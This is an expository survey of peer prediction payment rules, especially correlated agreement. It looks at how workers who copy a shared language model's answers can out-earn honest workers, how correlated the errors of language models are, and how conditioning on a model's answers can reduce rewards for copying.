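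Zhang and colleagues tested how well plain CA separates copiers from genuine workers. They took four sets of human labels and replaced up to 20% of the workers with simulated copiers of GPT-4, along with other cheaters who guessed or mostly gave the most common label. On three sets, where workers judged whether social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, a genuine worker outscored a cheater 84% to 92% of the time on average. On the fourth, where workers compared pairs of chatbot answers, the average was 70%, and in the worst tenth of the mixtures it was 43% or less, so cheaters usually scored higher. CA also did worse as the share of copiers rose.

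In the chatbot comparisons, GPT-4's labels had more mutual information with a human's labels than two experts' labels had with each other. In the formula, b was larger than a, and the threshold was zero. GPT-4 was a better predictor than the experts of what another person would say, which is what CA pays for. This doesn't show that it judged better than they did, because GPT-4 is an old model and the answers to such comparisons are partly a matter of taste.

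### Answers keyed to the wording of the task

Reporters can be paid for agreeing on answers that contain no information about the truth. Suppose two reporters say yes if the task description has an even number of letters and no if it has an odd number. They always agree on the same task and agree half the time on different tasks, so they earn 0.50, the same as two reporters who never make a mistake.

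Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that reporters can agree on an answer to almost any task by hashing its description, which means using a fixed function to scramble the text into a number. With n equally common answers, reporters who use the same hash earn 1 − 1/n from each other, or 0.80 for five grades. Two honest graders who are each right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes fall evenly on the other four grades, earn 0.45.

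Random task order prevents reporters from coordinating on task numbers, but not on the tasks' wording. Reporters have to read a task to answer it, and its wording lets them tell it from every other task.

Other multi-task rules have the same problem. Under Shannon's mutual information, the letter-counters earn 1 bit per task and honest reporters earn about 0.096. Under Kong's determinant mechanism, the letter-counters earn about 7.7 times as much as honest reporters. A payment rule that measures only how strongly reports are related pays the most for a perfect relation, and reporters can produce one without effort by applying the same rule to the text.

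A lone letter-counter earns nothing from honest peers, so the threshold is 26.5%, higher than for the model. Reporters also have to settle on the same rule, which strangers can't easily do. In *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), a later version of their work, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown concede that a large class might not agree on which superficial feature of an essay to use. But they think students who combine several features, such as length, spelling and references, could still arrive at similar grades. A popular language model makes this much easier, because people who consult it to save time coordinate without meaning to.

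### Output agreement and common knowledge

An earlier, related result concerns the simpler rule that pays only for matches. Waggoner and Chen studied what information this rule collects, since it often doesn't collect what people privately know. In their example, a player who recognises a picture of a woodcock may still type "bird", because the other player might not know what a woodcock is.

They prove that output agreement elicits *common knowledge*, meaning what all the reporters know, know that the others know, and so on. For any question and any information the reporters have, everyone giving the answer that fits their common knowledge is a strict equilibrium. If all reporters have seen a model's answer, know that the others have too, and so on, that answer is common knowledge. If they have no other common knowledge about the task, the theorem's equilibrium is for everyone to repeat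 the model's answer.

Reporters may also talk themselves out of a correct answer. In another of Waggoner and Chen's examples, the answer is either a star or a triangle, and there are three possible situations:

| Situation | Probability | Correct answer | What Amanda can tell | What Ben can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | star | it is 1 | it is 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 35% | triangle | it is 2 or 3 | it is 1 or 2 |
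| 3 | 25% | triangle | it is 2 or 3 | it is 3 |

Amanda always knows the answer. Ben can't tell situation 1 from situation 2, and in either one he thinks a star is slightly more likely (53%). When the answer is a triangle, there is a 58% chance that the situation is 2 and Ben will say "star", so Amanda should say "star" to match him. Ben works out that she will always say "star", so he always says it too, although the triangle is correct 60% of the time and in situation 3 they are both certain that it is correct.

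Waggoner and Chen also prove that no payment rule can guarantee a strict equilibrium with more specific answers than common knowledge supports, unless it assumes something about what reporters know. If one expert is among people who know nothing, their reports are the same whatever she sees, so the answer that pays her best after one signal also pays her best after any other. Multi-task rules avoid this limit by making assumptions, including that each report depends only on the reporter's intended signal. Copying violates that assumption.

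### When peer prediction makes incentives worse

Gao and colleagues consider payment rules that use only the reports and require no knowledge of the distribution of signals. They show that for any such rule, there is a setting in which all reporters are better off relying on the same low-effort signal than working honestly.

Take any signal distribution for which the rule makes honesty an equilibrium, and suppose the careful signals and the low-effort signals both follow it. The reports then have the same distribution whichever signal people use. Because payments depend only on the reports, the expected payment is also the same, and reporters who use the low-effort signal save the effort.

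A buyer can break the tie with *spot checks*, which compare some reports with a verified answer. In a 2016 paper subtitled "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse", Gao and colleagues compare using peer prediction to pay for the unchecked tasks with paying a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the report. They prove that peer prediction increases the number of checks needed, even though it uses more information.

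In the running example, suppose honest work costs 0.02 per task, and a checked report earns 1 if it matches the verified answer, minus the chance of matching it by habit. Honest work then earns 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 on a checked task, and copying earns 0.20. If the other tasks pay a fixed amount, the extra 0.10 on checked tasks only has to cover the cost of honest work. The buyer must therefore check at least 20% of tasks, since 0.10 × 20% = 0.02. Honesty is then the best choice whatever anyone else does.

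With CA on the unchecked tasks, the checks also have to outweigh the 0.50 that copiers earn from each other. The buyer must check about 81% of tasks for honest reporters to be better off as a group than copiers, and 83% for a single reporter to want to stop copying when everyone else copies. Gao and colleagues show that the fixed payment never needs more checks than peer prediction to rule out the equilibrium in which everyone reports a low-effort signal. This holds for every rule of this kind that they know of, including Dasgupta and Ghosh's and CA. They assume that the low-effort signal is spread evenly over the answers, as a hash is, and that the buyer doesn't mind how much is paid out in total. The second assumption is reasonable for grades or points, but less so for money.

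The comparison depends on what the buyer wants to rule out. Suppose the buyer can check only 5% of tasks. Under the fixed payment, checking gives honest work an advantage of 0.005 per task, which is less than the effort costs, so everyone copies. With CA on the other tasks, a reporter among honest peers earns about 0.17 after effort by working and 0.12 by copying, so honesty remains an equilibrium. Peer prediction makes things worse if reporters drift toward the best-paid equilibrium, but if they start out honest and stay that way, it can achieve with 5% of tasks checked what would otherwise require checking 20%.

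### Which equilibrium do reporters end up in?

The few experiments on this point have mixed results. Besides the two conflicting ones from 2014, Gao and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people reported truthfully. Shnayder and colleagues cite their own simulations of *replicator dynamics*, a model of learning in which strategies become more common if they earn more than average and die out otherwise. In those simulations, honesty was much more stable under rules that pay more for it than for any other strategy.

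With a shared model, CA isn't such a rule. In the running example, replicator dynamics would eliminate copying if fewer than 13.6% of reporters copied at the start, and would otherwise spread it to everyone. The starting point therefore matters more than which equilibrium pays best. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found up to 40% of workers on a crowdsourcing platform used language models to summarise texts. The workers didn't necessarily use the same model, and summaries aren't yes/no answers, but a share that large would be well above the 13.6% threshold.

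The older experiments may be a poor guide here. Their participants could gain from collusion only by guessing which uninformative answer the others would choose. A worker who copies a model's answers to save time gets the extra pay without having to guess what the others will do.

Shnayder and colleagues reply to Gao and colleagues with the condition mentioned earlier, that the intended signal must have a higher CA score than any shortcut. But a shortcut that gives everyone the same answer on each task, with yes and no equally common across tasks, already has the highest possible score, so noisy human judgements can't beat it. The condition is more plausible when the shortcut is a low-effort signal that people read differently, such as a quick impression of an essay.

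Another reply, proposed by Luca de Alfaro and others in 2015, is to arrange students in a tree, with instructors checking the top layer and peer prediction setting the pay for the layers below. If each student's peer comes from the layer above, honesty in one layer can give the next layer a reason to be honest. In the running example, a student with an honest peer earns 0.18 for working and 0.12 for copying, so working is better as long as the effort costs less than 0.06. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, but Gao and colleagues point out that students must know which layer they are in.

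Some reporters may also do the work regardless of pay, a case that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown left for future research in 2020. The threshold gives a rough estimate for the running example. Ignoring the effort saved, copying never earns more than working if more than 86.4% of a reporter's peers always do the work. Counting an effort cost of 0.03 per task raises that share to 93.2%.

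## How correlated are the errors of language models?

Under CA, two reporters who copy the same model earn 0.50 from each other because their answers always match. Reporters who consult different models can earn nearly as much if those models tend to make the same mistakes. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 estimated how often models share mistakes, but they used different measures, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

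### What the studies measure

Raw agreement is the simplest measure but the least useful, because it can rise as models become more accurate even if their errors stay independent. Two models that are each right on 82% of yes/no questions, with independent errors, give the same answer to about 70% of them. If both improve to 95%, they agree on about 90%. Researchers therefore look at the mistakes instead, in several ways.

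| Measure | What can raise it besides a shared cause |
|---|---|
| Agreement on all answers | higher accuracy |
| Agreement when both models are wrong | one wrong answer that tempts everybody |
| Correlation between records of right and wrong answers | some questions being harder than others |
| Correlation between forecast errors | outcomes that are hard to predict |
| How often several models are all wrong, relative to independence | some questions being harder than others |

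Measuring how often two models agree when both are wrong is only informative if there are at least three possible answers, because two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match.

### Agreement on wrong answers

The largest of these studies, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions). For each pair of models, it calculated how often the two picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

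When two models both answered a question on Helm incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Two Llama models from Meta, one apparently built on the other, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, the figure was 99.9%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

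Random choice is a weak baseline. If 75% of all wrong answers to a question fall on one tempting option and the rest are split evenly between the other two, two models that err independently would give the same wrong answer about 59% of the time when both are wrong. That is almost exactly the Helm average.

Comparing pairs of models is more informative, since they all answered the same questions. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models of average accuracy, with different developers and architectures, gave the same wrong answer in about 40% of cases where both were wrong. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to that rate, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. Question wording can't explain these differences, so they are good evidence that models inherit mistakes from a common source.

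Agreement on errors also rose with accuracy, from about 60% to 74% on Helm when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging. It may also be that accurate models miss only questions with a very tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key, where independent models would also choose the same wrong answer. These explanations are hard to separate with the leaderboard data.

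Correlated errors distort grading, whatever their cause. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high because the mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct. More accurate models scored too low because they lost credit for correct answers where the key was wrong.

### Right and wrong on the same questions

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three models decide the outcomes of 1,189 yes/no prediction-market questions, such as whether an index had passed a certain level. Each model saw the same search results. Two of the models were DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The third, from OpenAI, is listed as GPT-5 nano in the methods section but as GPT-4o in the results tables.

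Each model was right 81% to 82% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.53 for the OpenAI model and Llama, 0.58 for the OpenAI model and DeepSeek, and 0.69 for DeepSeek and Llama. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

As a result, voting hardly helped. Three independent models with this accuracy would reach about 91% by majority vote, but these reached 82.9%. All three were wrong together on 114 questions, when about 7 would be expected if their errors were independent. By these figures, two reporters who copied different models would give the same answer 86% to 91% of the time, so switching models would do little to stop CA from rewarding copying.

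Some of these shared errors came from the evidence the models were given. All three models predicted that the actor Glen Powell would not host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* because none of the ten sources mentioned him, but he did host. In another case, the sources implied Medicaid cuts of about $825 billion, above the $800 billion in the question. All three models identified this but still answered no, because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. Giving each model its own search results might have prevented the first mistake, but probably not the second.

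Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Accuracy fell to 76%, which Kota blames on confidently wrong models persuading the others. But 45 answers went from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of only two, so most of the drop must have come from something else in the setup.

### Forecast errors

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the highest correlations. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had already resolved. A model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of each pair of models had correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, averaging 0.77. The average was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

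Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters and concludes that the three models act like one forecaster with some noise. The human range comes from earlier literature, not from people answering these 568 questions, and the definition of error makes the comparison unreliable.

The errors of two forecasts correlate even if the forecasts are independent, because the same outcome is subtracted from both. Suppose half of the outcomes are yes, and two people who know nothing guess independently, with guesses that average 50% and have a standard deviation of 20 points. When the answer is yes, both guesses are too low, and when it is no, both are too high. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each guess has a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86. This is higher than the correlation for the three models.

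To measure the shared errors that matter for peer prediction, you would correlate the forecasts separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no. The two guessers' forecasts would then have zero correlation. A smaller test by Kim and colleagues has the same problem. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, subtracted the same human rating from every model's rating, and found correlations of about 0.65 between models from different companies.

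The three models did share a bias, each overestimating the chance of yes by 7 to 14 points on average. Spiro also looked for signs that people were copying ChatGPT, using 179 questions open both before and after its release in November 2022. Human forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts, but the models' influence was not statistically significant once Spiro accounted for movement toward the true outcome. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also much more accurate than these models, so they have less reason to copy them than most paid workers do.

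### Hard questions look like shared causes

Errors can be correlated without any shared source, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose two reporters are always right on the easy half of the tasks and right 60% of the time on the hard half, with independent errors on every task. Each is right 80% of the time overall, as in the running example. But they are both wrong on 8% of tasks instead of 4%, the correlation between their errors is 0.25 instead of zero, and CA pays them 0.26 instead of 0.18.

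Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, tried to separate difficulty from other causes of correlated errors. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints, and had each of four players secretly follow one of two conventions for using hints. They gave models transcripts of the first two rounds of 250 games and asked which convention each player was following. They ran every model four times per game and treated the runs as copies of the model judging the same teammate.

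They then fitted an *item-response model*, a standard tool from educational testing, in which only a teammate's difficulty and a model's accuracy affect the chance of an error. The last column below compares how often three copies were all wrong with how often the item-response model predicted they would be. Ratios between 0.90 and 1.12 are within the range expected from chance. The other columns cover only teammates who had received a hint, which is the only evidence of their convention.

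| Model | One copy wrong | Three copies all wrong | All wrong if independent | Ratio to prediction from difficulty and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.66 |

Copies of every model failed together far more often than independent reporters would. For GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku 4.5, difficulty and accuracy account for all of this excess. Copies of Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 failed together more often than difficulty and accuracy explain, and the unexplained part grew with accuracy. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a hinted teammate, the other three did too 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini.

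The difficulty estimate relies on the models' own answers, so a misconception that all five models share would count as difficulty. The ratios therefore measure only what is specific to one model, and may understate how much of the joint failure comes from common training.

Mixing models removed the model-specific part of the correlation. In teams of three different Claude models, the ratio was 1.02, and all three members misread a hinted teammate 7.5% of the time. Three copies of Opus 5.5 failed together more often, even though the mixed teams were less accurate on average. Still, 7.5% is about 15 times the rate for independent errors. At maximum reasoning effort, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens, but it was no more accurate on hinted teammates and its copies failed together as often as before.

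People's errors are also correlated. Beaumaster and Schrater found that three people labelling images were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The figure was 2.7 times both for judging actors' emotions and for forecasting world events. The forecasting data also show a shared cause. Two forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two from different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training were not wrong together more often.

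### How many independent reporters are they worth?

Suppose each reporter's error is the sum of a part that everyone shares and a part of their own. Let σ² be the variance of one reporter's error and ρ the shared part's fraction of it, which is also the correlation between any two reporters' errors. Averaging k reports divides the individual part by k but leaves the shared part alone. As Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, derive, the variance of the average error is

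$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\big[1 + (k-1)\rho\big].$$

For n independent reporters, it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of independent reporters:

$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

| Correlation | 3 reporters | 10 reporters | Unlimited reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (low end of the range cited for people) | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.30 (high end) | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.60 (average in the prediction-market study) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
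| 0.77 (average in the forecasting study) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation can't raise this above 1.3. For a correlation of ρ, the limit is 1/ρ.

The formula describes how much averaging reduces error, whatever the source of the correlation. The two guessers who know nothing also count as little more than one reporter, because averaging their guesses can't predict the outcome. A low effective number therefore doesn't prove that the reporters' errors share a cause. The formula assumes that every pair has the same correlation and every reporter is equally noisy.

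Beaumaster and Schrater define the effective number differently, as the number of independent reporters who would all be wrong together as often as the copies are. If one copy is wrong with probability q and all the copies are wrong with probability Q, the number is log Q / log q. On hinted teammates, three copies of GPT-5.4-mini are equivalent to 1.64 independent reporters, and three copies of Opus 5.5 to 1.11. Kota's three models have an effective number of about 1.4 under either definition, but the two definitions don't generally agree, because one is based on averages and the other on how often all the reporters are wrong.

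### Voting rules that model dependence

If a buyer knows how the reporters' errors are related, it can count their votes accordingly. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, do this with a model from physics that describes how neighbouring magnets align. With votes J of 1 for yes and 0 for no, the probability of a set of votes when the true answer is y is proportional to

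$$\exp\Big(\sum_j h^{(y)}_j J_j + \sum_{j<k} W^{(y)}_{jk} J_j J_k\Big).$$

Each h describes how readily one judge says yes, and each W describes how strongly two judges tend to say yes together beyond what the true answer explains. If every W is zero, the judges are conditionally independent, as in the Dawid-Skene model. If the W values are the same for both true answers, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but the weights and threshold account for the dependence. If the W values differ between the two answers, the best rule also depends on which pairs of judges said yes.

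Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a rule that ignores dependence between judges can keep making errors however many judges are added, even if each judge is better than chance. Suppose yes and no are equally likely to be the true answer. When the answer is yes, 95% of judges vote yes three times out of four, and 95% vote no the rest of the time. When the answer is no, 70% of judges vote no. A rule that assumes independence treats a 95% no vote as overwhelming evidence for no, so it is wrong on 12.5% of tasks. But with many judges, a true no almost never produces a 95% no vote, so a rule that accounts for this pattern would answer yes and be right almost every time.

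The method was tested with ten judges: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, two open-weight OpenAI models, three Llama models, DeepSeek V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a summary was accurate.

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote assuming independence | Same W for both answers | Different W for each answer |
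|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

Modelling dependence added 6 to 10 percentage points to the accuracy of the weighted vote, using the same votes. The method uses 1,000 to 3,000 items without verified answers, and alternates between estimating the true answers from the current parameters and re-estimating the parameters from those answers.

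But the method has many parameters to estimate. With ten judges, the independent model has 21, the version with the same W for both answers has 66, and the most flexible version has 111. The method therefore needs several judges. Three judges' votes can form only eight patterns, which gives seven independent frequencies, too few to determine the 10 or 13 parameters of the dependent versions. The most flexible version needs at least five judges to have as many frequencies as parameters, and even then the solution may not be unique.

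The theorems assume that the parameters are known. Balasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that their approximate estimation procedure finds the right ones, and recommend checking calibration on a small set of verified answers. The estimates also describe particular judges, so if paid reporters can switch between their own judgement and a model's answer, the W values change with their behaviour and the buyer has to estimate them again.

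## Can payments leave out what a shared model already says?

CA pays for any correlation between two reporters' answers, so it pays reporters who copy from the same model. A buyer who can find out what the model answers could instead pay only for the correlation that the model's answers don't explain. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) proposed this idea in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, before there were capable language models, for people who bring different amounts of effort or expertise to the same task.

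One example is the question of which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. A reporter who knows this and is paid for agreement earns more by answering "Florida". Another example is a student who grades essays by checking the name at the top and looking for typos. The grades are biased as well as noisy, since every student who skims this way will overrate a polished essay with a large conceptual error.

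Their solution assumes that people with more expertise, or who make more effort, know what people with less would answer. Someone who knows that the answer is Maine also knows that most people will say Florida, and a careful grader has also noticed the typos. The designer can then ask careful reporters for both answers and pay them mainly for the difference.

### Paying for what extra effort adds

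*Conditional mutual information* measures how much learning A reduces your uncertainty about B once you know C. You can calculate it by grouping the tasks by the value of C, finding the mutual information between A and B within each group, and averaging the results, weighted by group size.

Kong and Schoenebeck rank the ways of doing a task by effort and ask reporters for the answer they got at each level. A reporter's pay is a sum over levels,

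$$\sum_m \alpha_m \, I\big(\text{reporter's answers};\ \text{peer's answer at level } m \,\big|\, \text{peer's answers at lower levels}\big),$$

where α_m is a weight that the buyer chooses. The data-processing inequality applies to each term, so reporters can't gain by misstating what they found.

In their worked example, graders can look at an essay's length, its writing or its quality. Half of the essays are long, and length is unrelated to quality. Writing and quality are both good or both bad in 80% of essays. Graders always judge length correctly, but they judge writing correctly 90% of the time and quality 70% of the time. The table gives the Shannon information, in natural units, that a grader's answers carry about a peer's.

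| What the grader looks at | Length | Writing, beyond length | Quality, beyond length and writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Length and writing | 0.693 | 0.222 | 0.0041 | 0.919 |
| All three | 0.693 | 0.226 | 0.0115 | 0.931 |

If the buyer paid for the total, a grader who checked only length and writing would earn 99% as much as a careful one, and about three quarters of the careful grader's pay would be for noticing the essay's length. In the quality column, the careful grader earns 2.8 times as much as the one who checked only length and writing.

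The buyer still has to choose the weights. Suppose two of ten graders can judge length, writing and quality with efforts of 1, 2 and 5, while the other eight need 1, 4 and 10. Kong and Schoenebeck calculate that the cheapest weights are almost zero for length, 0.556 for writing and 423.9 for quality. Careful work then pays 5 and checking the writing pays 1.86, so careful work pays the two efficient graders just enough to match their effort, and the others do nothing. The calculation assumes that the buyer knows the amounts of information exactly. In practice the buyer would have to estimate an amount as small as 0.0115 from reports, and the weight would multiply any error by 424.

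For a batch of similar tasks, Kong and Schoenebeck apply this idea with a rule like Dasgupta and Ghosh's, but they draw the bonus and penalty tasks only from tasks with the same low-effort signals. If two students give every typo-free essay a high mark, they agree as often on different essays as on the same one, so the bonus and penalty cancel and they earn nothing. Students also can't earn more by working carefully on only some tasks. The rule needs at least two reporters on each task for whom careful work is worthwhile, because otherwise there is nobody to compare a careful answer with. For a single question, Kong and Schoenebeck instead ask reporters to predict the answers that others give at each level.

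Other researchers have built on the approach. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) combines it with Schoenebeck and Yu's rule, in which one reporter predicts another, to reward careful reviews of scientific papers. Kong, Li and colleagues, in *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*, look for a way to rank answers by sophistication without knowing the ranking in advance.

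The central assumption doesn't suit language models, because someone who labels comments carefully doesn't know what GPT-4 would answer unless they ask it. But Kong and Schoenebeck suggest that the buyer could get the low-effort information from machine learning instead of from reporters, which removes the need for the assumption.

### CA among tasks where the model gives the same answer

Zhang and colleagues turn this suggestion into a mechanism they call *conditioned CA*. It doesn't ask reporters for anything except their answers:

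1. The buyer has a language model answer the tasks, or some of them. The model's answer to a task is the buyer's *sample*.
2. The buyer sorts the tasks into groups by sample. For yes/no questions, one group contains the tasks where the sample is yes and the other those where it is no.
3. Within each group, the buyer estimates a Delta matrix from the reports and gives a pair of answers a score of 1 if its entry is positive and 0 otherwise.
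4. For each task that a reporter answered, the buyer picks a random peer who answered it too and scores their two answers. The buyer then subtracts the score of the reporter's answer paired with the peer's answer to a random task from the same group.
5. The reporter's final score is the average within each group, weighted by the group's share of all tasks.

Step 3 pools all reporters' reports because there is rarely enough data for a separate table for each pair. The mechanism therefore assumes that everyone's signals follow the same distribution, as the original CA does.

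In the running example, honest reporters are right 80% of the time and copiers submit the answer of a model that is right 70% of the time. If the buyer's sample is exactly the answer that the copiers got, the correct answer is yes on 70% of the tasks where the sample is yes. Two honest reporters in this group have a diagonal Delta entry of 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0756, by the same formula as before, so they earn twice that, or 0.151. The "no" group gives the same result. Conditioning lowers honest pay from 0.18 because the model's answer already contains some of what honest reporters know.

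Under conditioned CA, copiers earn nothing, whether their peer is honest or another copier, because a copier always gives the same answer within each group and CA pays nothing for answers that ignore the task. Under plain CA, with effort costing 0.03 per task, copying becomes worthwhile once 6.8% of peers copy. Under conditioned CA, honest work pays better until about 80% of peers copy. Above that, too few honest peers remain for careful work to cover its cost. If everyone copies, everyone earns zero and nobody gains by being the only one to work.

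### When the model doesn't repeat itself

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so the buyer's sample will sometimes differ from what the copiers got. Suppose the model's usual answer is right 70% of the time, and each sample independently matches that answer 90% of the time. The buyer and each copier take one sample each.

Among the tasks where the buyer's sample is yes, the usual answer is yes 90% of the time. In the other 10%, two copiers still tend to agree on no, and CA pays them for it. Their Delta entry is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0576, so they earn 0.115. The buyer's sample is now right only 66% of the time, so conditioning on it removes less of what honest reporters know, and honest reporters earn 0.162.

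| Pair | Plain CA, exact answer | Conditioned CA, exact answer | Plain CA, noisy samples | Conditioned CA, noisy samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest reporters | 0.18 | 0.151 | 0.18 | 0.162 |
| An honest reporter and a copier | 0.12 | 0 | 0.096 | 0.035 |
| Two copiers | 0.50 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.115 |

Honest work now earns the most, but everyone copying is still an equilibrium, because a lone honest reporter among copiers earns 0.035 and would earn 0.115 by copying. If effort is ignored, copying becomes the better choice once about 61% of peers copy, compared with 27% under plain CA.

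Conditioned CA protects honest reporting less well when reporters are less accurate. If honest reporters are right only 70% of the time, a pair of them earns 0.072, less than the 0.115 that two copiers earn. Honesty remains an equilibrium, because a lone copier among honest peers earns only 0.023, but copying pays more once about 35% of peers copy.

### What the buyer's sample has to explain

The guarantee that Zhang and colleagues prove for every possible strategy rests on two assumptions:

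- Once you know the buyer's sample, a copier's answer says almost nothing more about the truth.
- Once you know the buyer's sample and the truth, one copier's answer says almost nothing about another's.

Let n be the number of possible answers, δ the largest error in the first assumption and ε the largest error in the second. The theorem states that no strategy can raise a reporter's expected pay above the honest level by more than

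$$n^2(\varepsilon + 2\delta) + 2n^3\delta.$$

If honest pay exceeds this amount, reporters who copy or guess on some or all tasks also earn strictly less than honest ones.

The proof shows that within a group of tasks with the same sample, a model's answer is almost unrelated to anything the peer knows. Mixing that answer into a report therefore acts much like adding random noise, which can't raise the score because of the data-processing inequality. When both errors are zero, as when the buyer has the copiers' exact answer, the guarantee is exact. Reporters then also can't gain by lying to distort the table that the mechanism learns.

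The bound quickly becomes useless as the errors grow. With the noisy samples above, δ is about 0.029 and ε about 0.105, so the bound is about 1.1. On the theorem's scale, which is twice the CA score, no pair of reporters can earn more than 1 on yes/no questions. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee here, although honest reporting still earns more than copying, guessing or any blend of a reporter's own answer with the model's.

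Zhang and colleagues also argue that the assumptions are necessary. They construct a case where two copiers' answers remain correlated after conditioning, and where reporters earn more than they would by being honest if they say no only when their own answer and the model's are both no. With a leftover correlation of 0.1, this strategy earns 0.64 and honesty earns 0.56, again on the doubled scale. The construction is flawed because it makes a reporter's own answer and the model's depend on each other even when the truth is known, which the paper's model rules out. But the conclusion seems right. The 70% reporters above fit the model, and they earn less than copiers. More generally, if conditioning leaves any positive correlation between copiers' answers, honest reporters with weak enough signals will earn less than copiers.

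So the strong assumptions are needed to rule out every strategy for every kind of reporter. But for reporters who sometimes work and otherwise copy or guess, Zhang and colleagues prove that a weaker assumption is enough. It compares three amounts of conditional mutual information:

$$I(\text{honest};\text{honest}\mid \text{sample}) > \max\big\{\,I(\text{copier};\text{copier}\mid \text{sample}),\ I(\text{copier};\text{honest}\mid \text{sample})\,\big\}.$$

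As under plain CA, the best-paid pair is always two honest reporters, two copiers or one of each, and the assumption is that two honest reporters earn the most. In the noisy example, the assumption holds for the 80% reporters, because 0.162 is more than both 0.115 and 0.035, but fails for the 70% reporters. Even where it holds, it only makes universal honesty pay more than universal copying, and copying can still spread once enough people do it.

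### Do the assumptions hold for real models?

Zhang and colleagues checked the assumptions on the same human labels they used to test plain CA. Five workers judged each of the 3,459 social media comments. Two ordinary workers and two experts rated each of the 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale.

Five models answered the same questions: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, and three smaller models, Mistral 7B (version 0.3), Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. Llama and Gemini models refused to answer the questions about toxicity. Each of the five models answered every question three times, so that one answer could serve as the buyer's sample and the other two as copiers' answers.

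The strong assumptions generally failed. Conditioning on one answer from a model reduced the correlation between its other answers and people's answers but didn't remove it. Conditioning on a different model's answer often left much more of the correlation. With five possible answers, the theorem's bound allows a gain of 0.325 even if the errors in both assumptions are only 0.001. That gain is larger than the conditional mutual information between two people in any of the chatbot comparisons.

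The weak assumption did much better. The table shows how much information two people's answers still share once the buyer knows one answer from the model, and how much two further answers from that model still share. These numbers use the version of mutual information that sums the absolute Delta entries, so the expected CA score is half as large.

| Task | Two people, given GPT-3.5 | Two copies of GPT-3.5 | Two people, given GPT-4 | Two copies of GPT-4 |
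|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.192 | 0.032 | 0.165 | 0.029 |
| Offensive comments | 0.208 | 0.127 | 0.151 | 0.092 |
| Toxic comments | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.199 | 0.104 |
| Chatbot comparisons | 0.267 | 0.226 | 0.225 | 0.256 |

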